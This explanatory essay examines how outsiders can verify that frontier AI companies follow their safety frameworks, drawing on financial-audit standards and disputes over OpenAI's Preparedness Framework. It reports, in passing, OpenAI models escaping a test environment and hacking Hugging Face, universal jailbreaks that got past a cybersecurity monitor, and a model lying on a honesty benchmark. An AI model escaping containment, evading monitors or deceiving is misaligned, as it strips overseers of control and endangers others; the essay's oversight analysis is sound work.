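# Verifying that AI governance controls work and that their overseers are independent

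## Written controls, working controls and independent ones

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for themselves on which abilities make a model dangerous, which protections the company must have in place before customers can use it, and who decides. Governments have started to require these rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish such a framework, and developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to adopting one. Engineers also build comparable rules into AI systems, for example by having one component propose an action and another authorise it.

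Reading the rules does not show whether anyone follows them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more would not solve this, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. They want outside auditors with access to non-public information, who would give each audit an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence it supports. Financial auditors and computer security specialists faced the same underlying problem before AI and have already worked out most of the vocabulary for it.

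### The documents

A *governance document* is a text, such as a board committee's charter, that sets out how people must run a company or an AI system.

The written control that gets most attention is the safety framework, an AI company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For instance, a model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for these frameworks, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template has headings for risk tiers, mitigations, evaluation standards, monitoring after release, responsibilities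 and record keeping, and marks which passages derive from the European code and which from Californian law. METR states that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a developer could fill in every heading and still have an inadequate framework.

Checking whether a company kept its safety rules requires specifying the document and its date, because a company can have several frameworks at once and versions can change quickly. OpenAI has both the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, and the older *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dying or suffering grave injuries, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework has a lower threshold, covering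 risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

A model specification (OpenAI's term) or constitution (Anthropic's) describes how the model should behave, and the company uses it in training. Topics can move between these documents and safety frameworks. In 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion risks from its *Preparedness Framework* and assigned them partly to its Model Spec. Board committee charters are more conventional corporate documents that give a group of directors duties and powers, such as a right to see safety reports.

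Software can enforce a policy written as a machine-readable file. The file might list the accounts that must approve a release, and a policy gate, which is software outside the model, then allows or blocks the release depending on whether they have approved it. Someone still has permission to edit the file. The security control catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency, even includes an option for privileged administrators to turn policy filters on and off under defined conditions.

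### Controls, and the ways they fail

A *control* is a specific step meant to prevent, detect or correct a specific failure. For example, a company might require a second person to sign off before anyone copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). An organisation can list many controls in a document without putting any into effect. NIST warns that merely restating controls does not produce a policy or a procedure; a procedure has to describe how people implement them.

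Auditors of company accounts ask two questions about a control. The first is whether it would achieve its aim if people carried it out as described, which is called *design effectiveness*. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that US auditors apply to public companies' controls over financial reporting, a design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if an existing control would miss its objective even when it operates as designed. For example, a rule that reviewers receive the safety tests a week after release is deficient even if the reviewers always follow it.

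*Operating effectiveness* is whether people carried out the control as described, every time it was due, over a stated period. If six releases in a year needed a sign-off and each has a valid one dated before the release, the sign-off operated effectively that year. One release without it is a deviation. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, applies a more lenient standard, under which a control can have some deviations and still count as effective, because financial controls offer only reasonable assurance. That tolerance suits a company that processes thousands of invoices, but it is a poor fit for one that releases a handful of dangerous models a year, because a single deviation could allow all the harm that the control exists to prevent.

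*Separation of duties* is a rule that no single person or component can both propose and approve a sensitive action, so the engineer who requests a release cannot also approve it. Under NIST's version, the organisation documents which duties need separating and then sets access permissions to match. NIST also wants different people to administer access and audit functions. Somebody with both jobs could grant an improper permission and then alter the record of it. Two people who collude can still defeat the rule, a limit NIST acknowledges by describing the benefit as a lower risk of malevolent activity "without collusion".

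Managers can also bypass a control by overriding it. An *override* is any route, authorised or not, by which an action goes ahead without the control, as when a chief executive orders a release while the review is still running. The PCAOB lists both improper management override and collusion among the inherent limits of internal control. But organisations plan some overrides in advance. NIST provides for an "audited override" in situations such as a threat to human life, limited to conditions and roles that the organisation defines beforehand. It also provides for emergency accounts that staff may activate without the normal authorisation. An override route therefore doesn't prove that a control is bad, but it is a problem when nobody has defined its conditions or when its use leaves no record.

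*Institutional independence* is an overseer's ability to reach and act on an unwelcome finding without the consent of the party it oversees. A committee has little of it if the chief executive can replace its members at short notice. The PCAOB uses a related idea, objectivity, which it defines as the ability to perform a task impartially and with intellectual honesty. It tells auditors not to use the work of people who have little objectivity, however competent they are. Objectivity is a quality of the person rather than the post, so an objective reviewer can still hold a post with little independence.

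### One rule and five questions

Take a rule of one sentence: "No model rated High is released until the safety committee has approved its safeguards report." The safeguards report describes the protections around the model and how well they work. The rule is invented, but it resembles real ones closely enough to be useful. An outsider who wants to know whether it protects anyone has to ask:

1. Has the company written the rule down, in a document now in force?
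2. Would the rule work if everyone followed it?
3. Does software enforce it, or only custom?
4. Did people follow it each time?
5. Could the committee have refused?

A yes to any of these is no evidence of a yes to the next.

The invented rule applies only to release, so damage that a model does during testing doesn't violate it. Such damage occurred in 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident as one reason for strengthening monitoring and containment at all stages of training. The *Preparedness Framework* is somewhat broader than the invented rule, because it also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model causing harm of its own accord) before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability.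 The invented rule also covers only models "rated" High, so if nobody gives a model that rating, the committee never has to see a report.

Even if the company fixes the wording, staff may still wait for the committee only out of habit. With software enforcement, the release system would block publication of a High-rated model until an approval arrived from the committee's account. The software could confirm that an approval exists but not that a committee member read the report, and an administrator might be able to turn the check off. Staff can also follow a rule by custom for years without software enforcing it. Establishing whether they did requires evidence of what they did in the past.

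That history includes who did the work. The PCAOB's test of operation includes checking whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence, which the text of a rule cannot show. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The existing text of the *Preparedness Framework* is compatible with both accounts.

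Whether a company followed its own rule can depend on dates as well as people. Version 2 of the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's model Astra as the first to meet the Critical threshold, two weeks after the news that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. To judge whether OpenAI kept to the rule, an outsider would need to know which wording was in force on each day, which standards the company had specified by then, and whether the obligation began with the first evidence about Astra or with the formal designation.

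Suppose the committee has approved all eight reports, each before the release. The control has operated perfectly, but this record is equally consistent with a company that prepares its reports well and a committee that cannot refuse. More approvals would not show which explanation is right. It would help to know what happens to the release, and to the committee's members, if the committee rejects a report.

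Under OpenAI's written framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the safeguards report. The group can recommend deployment, request further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can renew members' one-year terms. It can decide without the group, which the framework says does not have the ability to "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions.

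In the real document the group only advises, so the word "approved" in the invented rule would be wrong. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because one identifiable person answers for the decision and an internal group cannot deadlock the company. OpenAI also undertakes to document the group's decision and reasoning, so there should be a record if a leader overrules it. But a favourable recommendation from a group that cannot block a release is weaker evidence than approval from one that can.

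### Technical and institutional separation

Separation can be technical or institutional. Technical separation uses permissions and isolated components to control which accounts can publish a model, which programs can read which data, and which parts of an AI system can act without authorization from another part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased model weights. Institutional separation depends mainly on who appoints people, who pays them, whom they report to and who can remove them.

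A company can have a control that works technically but isn't independent. For example, its release software might require a cryptographic signature from the safety committee, with no bypass, while the chief executive picks the committee's members and ties their bonuses to the launch date. The chief executive can then get the signature despite the technical safeguard. A more common example is a two-person approval rule in which both people report to the manager who wants the release.

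The institutional kind can also exist on its own. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of the company's board. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the Trust to request external review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and to approve the choice of reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an earlier version of the policy required both the board and the Trust to approve a report if the decision to proceed rested partly on marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to existing dangers. These powers are outside management's control, but they apply to reports and reviewers, and they don't establish whether any release software requires the Trust's approval. Without such software, only respect for the rule would stop an engineer with the right credentials from publishing a model that the Trust had declined to approve.

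Permissions work well against a careless employee, an intruder or an AI agent that tries an action it has no right to take. They work much less well against an executive who can change the permissions or replace the people who hold them, so in that case the overseers' terms of appointment matter more. An auditor can test a permission by attempting the forbidden action and seeing whether the system blocks it, but has to infer a committee's independence from contracts, appointment rules and what happened the last time the committee said no.

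## From a policy sentence to a claim that can be tested

Two honest people could look at the same release and disagree about whether the company followed the rule "No model rated High is released until the safety committee has approved its safeguards report." An auditor avoids this by splitting the rule into parts and deciding what each part means before looking at any evidence.

| Part | What the sentence gives | What the auditor still needs |
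|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model "rated High" | Who gives the rating, from which tests, and whether a precautionary rating counts |
| Responsible person | "The safety committee" | Who its members were on that date and how many had to agree |
| Required action | Approval of the safeguards report | What the report must contain, and whether a conditional yes is an approval |
| Deadline | Before release | Whether a trial with a few customers is a release |
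| Evidence left behind | Nothing | A dated approval that identifies the model and the version of the report |
| Exceptions | None | Whether a small update to a released model needs a new approval |
| Override | None | Whether the chief executive can release anyway, and what record that leaves |

Once someone fills the gaps, a single counterexample can refute the claim. The claim might read, "Between January 1 and December 31, no model with a High rating became available to anyone outside the company unless three of the five committee members had already approved the current version of its safeguards report." The auditor can list the year's releases and look for one that breaks the rule. The threshold of three is arbitrary, but the company has to set one before the release, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one it happened to meet.

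Words that describe quality are harder to define. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires "robust and effective safeguards" that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a High model. The safeguards report should cover the ways harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk and any limitations of the information. An auditor can check that the report covers these topics, but there is no public threshold for "sufficiently".

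OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, shows how much the word "sufficiently" leaves to judgment. Expert testers spent 1,375 hours attacking a monitor that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that got past the monitor on every request in a sample set, and 14 that worked on most of the requests. The UK AI Security Institute built its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", arguing that jailbreaks are hard to find, that it also watches for accounts that misuse the model, and that it can fix weaknesses quickly. That argument is defensible, but someone else could reach the opposite verdict from the same results without misreading the rule. The framework says that OpenAI identifies an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so an auditor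 should ask for those thresholds and when OpenAI set them.

A trigger can be much more exact. In METR's template, a model enters the cyberattack tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive security tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers may disagree about which tasks to use, but they can run the tasks and count how many the model solves.

Exceptions to a policy also need to be turned into claims that can be tested. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can readily check only the announcement.

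### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but the model had passed the preset marks on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

The framework then in force, version 2 from April 2025, sets out the consequences in a table. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. According to the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out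 a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the safeguards column literally and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required protections. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards apply only when High cybersecurity capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated. OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions.

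The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because OpenAI could have put the condition next to the safeguard in the table and did not. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. An earlier outside summary, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability, though it added "probably". OpenAI's reading is still understandable, because safeguards exist to address risks and a reader might naturally carry a condition over from the risk column.

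Under long-range autonomy, a second table in the framework lists as a "potential response" that OpenAI require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Read literally, this supports the Midas Project, but it would also have required such reports for earlier models that OpenAI treated as High in biology. This suggests either that OpenAI never read the passage that way or that the problem began before Codex. An auditor with inside access could look for drafts or minutes from 2025 that record what the passage was meant to require, while the public has only an explanation published with the release.

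OpenAI's reading also creates a trigger that nobody could test properly. The system card says that the company lacked robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. Yet the card also says that the results of simulated network attacks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". And although OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it.

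On the Midas Project's reading, the system card is almost enough to decide the case. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The timing is still unresolved. The public argument was about the February 5 release, but the disputed safeguard was due before large-scale *internal* use, which may have begun earlier. An auditor would need to know when internal use became large-scale, and the framework sets no threshold for the number of users or tasks.

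### The "Critical" threshold dispute

In July 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, critics asked whether OpenAI had passed the framework's highest threshold.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it has either of two capabilities. The first is finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems, with suitable tools and no human intervention. The second is devising and carrying out novel attacks against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

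*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) collected the arguments. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models qualified as Critical on a plain reading, since they had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained several zero-day exploits. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to qualify. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if such an attack fell short of Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold works.

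Johnston also supplied the best counterargument, which is that the exploits might not have covered "all severity levels". Covering them all could require something as serious as control over the core of an operating system. Another objection is that a single intrusion doesn't demonstrate an ability to break into "many" critical systems. Both objections apply only to the definition about exploits, so the critics' case is stronger under the one about strategy. The framework's description of the risk gives attacks with novel zero-days as an example of novel operations. But relying on that example means interpreting a threshold through the risk column, which is what OpenAI did in February. Nobody can say whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, either, until there is a measure for "hardened".

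OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed Sol as High and could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the intrusion. The post gave no rating for the unreleased model involved in the intrusion.

The answer matters because a Critical rating triggers OpenAI's commitment to halt development until it has specified the matching standards. After the finding about Astra, OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued some training and evaluation that did. That would be a deviation if "halt" means "stop everything", but not if the new requirements were the standards OpenAI had to specify.

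Johnston revived the February argument too, pointing out that the models had now plainly shown long-range autonomy and asking where the misalignment safeguards were. This may not settle the matter, because the framework requires those safeguards for large-scale internal "deployment", and the models were taking a test when they escaped.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, so these arguments may now have legal consequences. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about their compliance.

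Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company followed it requires internal records and an agreed reading of the text. To show that a statement about compliance was misleading, an investigator has to compare it with those records. A regulator could therefore test OpenAI's remark to Nolan that it was "confident" in its compliance.

The law leaves most of the frameworks' content to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. Johnston describes it more harshly, saying a company can adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. This rewards vague drafting, because a company that makes few specific commitments is less likely to violate them. One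 choice California faces in implementing the law is how detailed the frameworks should be. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the law's limited requirements, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

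California's Attorney General enforces SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. When Nolan asked about the Codex complaint, the Attorney General's office said it could not confirm or deny an investigation. None of the published accounts of either dispute describes an enforcement action, so no court or regulator has yet ruled publicly on how to read an ambiguous framework.

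The law also did not cover the OpenAI intrusion, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the original bill a year earlier, asked California to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity while companies train and evaluate models.

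In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. The framework must describe, at a high level, the company's existing and planned processes for assessing and reducing systemic risks. METR's annotated template notes that the code does not prescribe risk tiers or the safeguards attached to them, so here too the company writes much of the standard it must meet. Outsiders may not see the whole standard, either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the company's European framework, so anyone who tests OpenAI's conduct against it could miss a duty that appears only in the full version.

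### Which version applied

OpenAI published its SB 53 framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, between the two disputes. Its top cybersecurity tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. The framework also omits the disputed sentence about misalignment safeguards. In February, the Midas Project could argue that the law bound OpenAI to the *Preparedness Framework*, but by July Nolan was describing that framework as a voluntary commitment. An auditor therefore has to determine which document was legally binding on the date in question.

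A new version of a policy can also remove a duty altogether. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to either put a matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause. Training a model past a threshold without the matching safeguard would have been a deviation in January but could have complied in March. For a training run that lasted from January to March, the auditor would have to split the period and test each part against the version in force at the time.

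Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. According to Gallagher, he said that the old version created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Auditors should take this seriously, because if triggering a rule has severe consequences for a company, the company has a reason to bias the measurement that triggers it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

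Gallagher objects that a commitment has little value if a company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that document would probably find full compliance and learn little. The Midas Project campaigns on this issue, so its view that the document is thin is a critic's, but anyone can compare the two texts.

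A testable claim also has to specify the model version. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. A record of which weights Google was serving to users that week would show whether this is true.

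### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing a rule so that a program can evaluate it and give the same answer whenever the facts are the same. A policy gate can then run the program before it allows a release, or before an AI agent takes an action. Here is the release rule in pseudocode:

```
# Release rule 1.0, in force from January 1, 2026
function may_release(model):
    rating = latest_rating(model)
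    if rating is missing:      return DENY
    if rating is below HIGH:   return ALLOW

    report = current_safeguards_report(model)
    if report is missing:      return DENY

    members = committee_members_today()
    votes   = valid_approvals(model, report, members)
    if count(votes) < 3:       return DENY
    return ALLOW
```

Even this short program adds three rules that the policy sentence doesn't contain. It blocks unrated models, which the sentence lets through. It prevents the release of a Critical model without approval, which a literal reading of the sentence would allow because it mentions only High. It also discards the vote of a member who approved the report and then left the committee. These may all be sensible choices, but a programmer shouldn't make them alone. The committee should approve each one and amend the written policy to match, because otherwise the program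 and the policy will differ.

Thresholds, roles, signatures, dates and the order of events translate well into testable claims if somebody has defined them. A number doesn't help if its scope is unclear. xAI's framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing it, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. If the rule had been written as a program, it would have had to include or exclude coding models explicitly, and readers could have seen which.

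A program can't test whether safeguards are "adequate" or "robust". The company can replace these words with a measurement, such as a requirement that a monitor catch at least 90% of the dangerous requests in a specified test set. OpenAI set a minimum like this for the filter that picks out cybersecurity conversations in Codex. But a monitor can pass the test and still miss attacks that the test set doesn't contain. Alternatively, a named person can sign a statement that the safeguards are adequate. The program then checks for the signature, and the person makes the judgement. Either approach is better than a field called `safeguards_adequate` that anyone can set to "true", because that field makes an opinion look like a fact.

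To check a translation of policy into code, the people who own the policy should write down the right answers for a set of concrete cases before they see the code. The most useful cases are the awkward ones, such as a model without a rating, a report that somebody edited after the vote, or a signature from a former member. A reviewer then runs the cases, matches every clause of the policy to a line of code and every line to a clause, and lists whatever has no match. Replaying past releases through the program can reveal other differences, although the program may be right where the old decision was wrong. For a rule this small, software can search every combination of inputs for one that allows a High model through with fewer than three votes. These checks don't catch false inputs, such as a rating that is too low.

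The Codex dispute is over one condition in such a program. In the Midas Project's version, High cybersecurity capability plus large-scale internal use triggers the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's version also requires long-range autonomy. If someone had asked OpenAI in 2025 whether the safeguards apply to a model with High cybersecurity capability and unknown autonomy, the company would have had to choose an interpretation before it had a model to release.

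### Ratings based on public documents

Outside organisations also grade companies on what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's summer *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

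An index like this can compare companies' promises and track changes to them. The summer edition found that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. It also criticised Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitments in version 3.0, and urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Careful readers can establish all of this from documents, and it bears directly on whether a control is well designed.

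The grades are much weaker evidence of whether anyone carried out the controls. A survey answer is the company's own account, and a model card describes the tests that the company chose to report. The panel members weighted the evidence at their own discretion and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or an average of sharply different views. One of the seven panel members is the president of Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI in both disputes. A reader can't tell how much this connection affected OpenAI's grade, if at all, though it doesn't show that the grade was unfair.

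The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and published the index in July, the month of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's C grade therefore does not reflect what the intrusion revealed about the company's safeguards.

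## How an auditor tests whether a control operates

Financial auditors have long had rules for weighing each kind of evidence from inside a company. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of control test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and reperformance.

### The four methods

Inquiry means asking people who know about the control. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, it can range from a formal written question to an informal conversation. When testing the rule that no High-rated model is released before the safety committee approves its safeguards report, the auditor might ask the committee's chair how members vote and an engineer what happens when a vote is late.

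Observation means watching staff carry out the control, for example by sitting in on a committee meeting. It shows only what happened while the auditor was present. People may also behave differently when watched, so a committee that usually approves reports in five minutes may take an hour when the auditor attends.

Inspection means examining records, such as the dated votes on each report. Records can cover a whole year, but their value depends on where they came from. The PCAOB treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is an original rather than a copy.

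In reperformance, the auditor independently carries out the control again and compares the results. To reperform a rating, the auditor applies the company's thresholds to the raw test scores and checks whether the model still rates below High. To test a policy gate, the auditor can submit a dummy High-rated model with no approvals and check whether the release system blocks it.

The PCAOB does not let an auditor conclude that a control is effective from inquiry alone. The person who runs a control knows how it should work, and may honestly describe that instead of what happened during a rushed launch. That person may not know that another team bypasses the control, or may have a reason to keep quiet about it. Interviewing ten people doesn't help much if all ten learned the procedure from the same training slides, and the PCAOB warns that gathering more of the same type of evidence cannot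 make up for the evidence's poor quality. OpenAI told a reporter that internal experts had confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor would treat that statement as a response to an inquiry, and would next ask for the experts' dated assessment and the data behind it.

As a narrow exception, an auditor who tested a low-risk control earlier in the year may only need to ask whether anything changed before year end. Audit firms have applied this exception too broadly. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), one team relied on inquiry alone for the last six months of the year, even for higher-risk controls and controls where responsibility for approvals had changed.

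Interviews are still useful because they help the auditor decide where to look. If an engineer mentions that the team uses the hotfix route when the committee is slow, the auditor can also inspect the releases that went through that route.

Review controls, in which a person reads something and decides whether it is good enough, need more than a check for signatures. The PCAOB warns that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. In its example of a better test, a company's four branch controllers compare their expenses each month with forecasts and the previous year's figures, investigate large differences and discuss them with the chief financial officer. The auditor obtains the figures that a controller used and repeats the comparison to see whether it identifies the same differences. The auditor also reads summaries of the discussions, checks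 what was done about the problems, and considers whether the threshold for a "large" difference is low enough to catch an error that matters.

The same test works for a safety committee. The auditor gives a qualified outsider the test results that members received, asks the outsider to list the weaknesses in the safeguards, and compares that list with the questions members asked. If testers had found six universal jailbreaks and the minutes recorded no question about them, three signatures would be weak evidence that members had examined the results. Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so this kind of reperformance can show that members engaged with the evidence but not that they reached the right answer.

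A good safety record is no substitute for these tests. The PCAOB tells auditors that the absence of errors in the accounts does not show that a control works. Likewise, a model that has caused no known harm since its release may have had no review and simply happened to be harmless.

### Following one case from start to finish

Auditors usually begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow a single transaction from its origin to the company's records, using the same documents and software as the staff. A walkthrough normally combines all four methods. At each important step, the auditor asks the people involved what the procedure requires of them, and also asks about other kinds of transaction.

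For a model release, the auditor might start with the raw output of a cybersecurity evaluation and trace it through the rating, safeguards report, votes and release system to the moment when the first customer could use the model. Handoffs between teams deserve the most attention. For example, the evaluation team might have tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from early May, training might have continued for two more weeks, and the committee might then have approved a report on that checkpoint. Each team would have followed its own instructions, but nobody would have reviewed the model that customers received.

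The PCAOB says that walkthroughs are ordinarily sufficient to evaluate a control's design effectiveness and, depending on the risk, may also provide enough evidence that it operates. That risk is high for a control over dangerous models, and a walkthrough covers only one case. The auditor, not the company, should choose the case, because a company will tend to offer the release that makes it look best.

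### Type 1 reports, Type 2 reports and certificates

Customers of cloud companies rarely audit their suppliers themselves. They ask for a SOC 2 report, which follows a framework from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide from the audit firm Wolf & Company, explains the two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design and implementation of controls at one point in time. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls operated effectively over a defined period, which the firm puts at six to 18 months. Companies typically get a Type 1 report for their first audit, or to start afresh after a significant event.

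The international standard ISAE 3402 makes the same distinction for controls that affect customers' financial reporting. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) reproduces the standard with guidance. According to that guidance, a Type 1 report provides no assurance that the controls achieved their objectives, because the auditor has obtained no assurance about their operation. A Type 2 report ordinarily covers at least six months, and the auditor cannot test less in the current year because an earlier year's results were good.

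If an AI company introduced its release rule on June 1 and an auditor examined it on June 2, a favourable Type 1 report could be correct even if the company ignored the rule from June 3 onwards. A Type 2 auditor would have to examine the releases from June to December.

A Type 2 report also gives its readers more to check. According to the Journal of Accountancy, SOC 2 reports can include the auditor's tests and results as well as an opinion. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the auditor discloses every deviation found in testing, even when the overall conclusion is favourable, because a deviation that seems minor to the auditor may matter a great deal to a particular customer. A customer who reads only the opinion can miss such a deviation.

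A report's scope matters as much as its type. SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A clean Type 2 report on an AI company could support a claim about who can open customers' data, but it would not normally cover whether a safety committee approved a model. ISAE 3402 also allows a company to leave a subcontractor's controls out of its report. If an AI company did this for a cloud provider that stores its model weights, the report would omit some of the most important security controls.

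arc42's *SOC 2*, a guide for software engineers, notes that SOC 2 produces an accountant's examination report, whereas ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, leads to a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the certification approach to AI. It sets requirements for an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside certification body audits the system and issues a certificate, normally for three years, with shorter surveillance audits during that period.

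Certification auditors look at records and interview staff, so the certificate is evidence of more than good paperwork. But it states only a scope and dates, and doesn't list each control with its tests and deviations. A company with a management system is also supposed to find and correct its own failures, so it could release a High-rated model without approval, record the mistake, change its procedure and keep its certificate. That is reasonable for a management standard, but someone who wants to know about that particular release needs the evidence in a Type 2 report.

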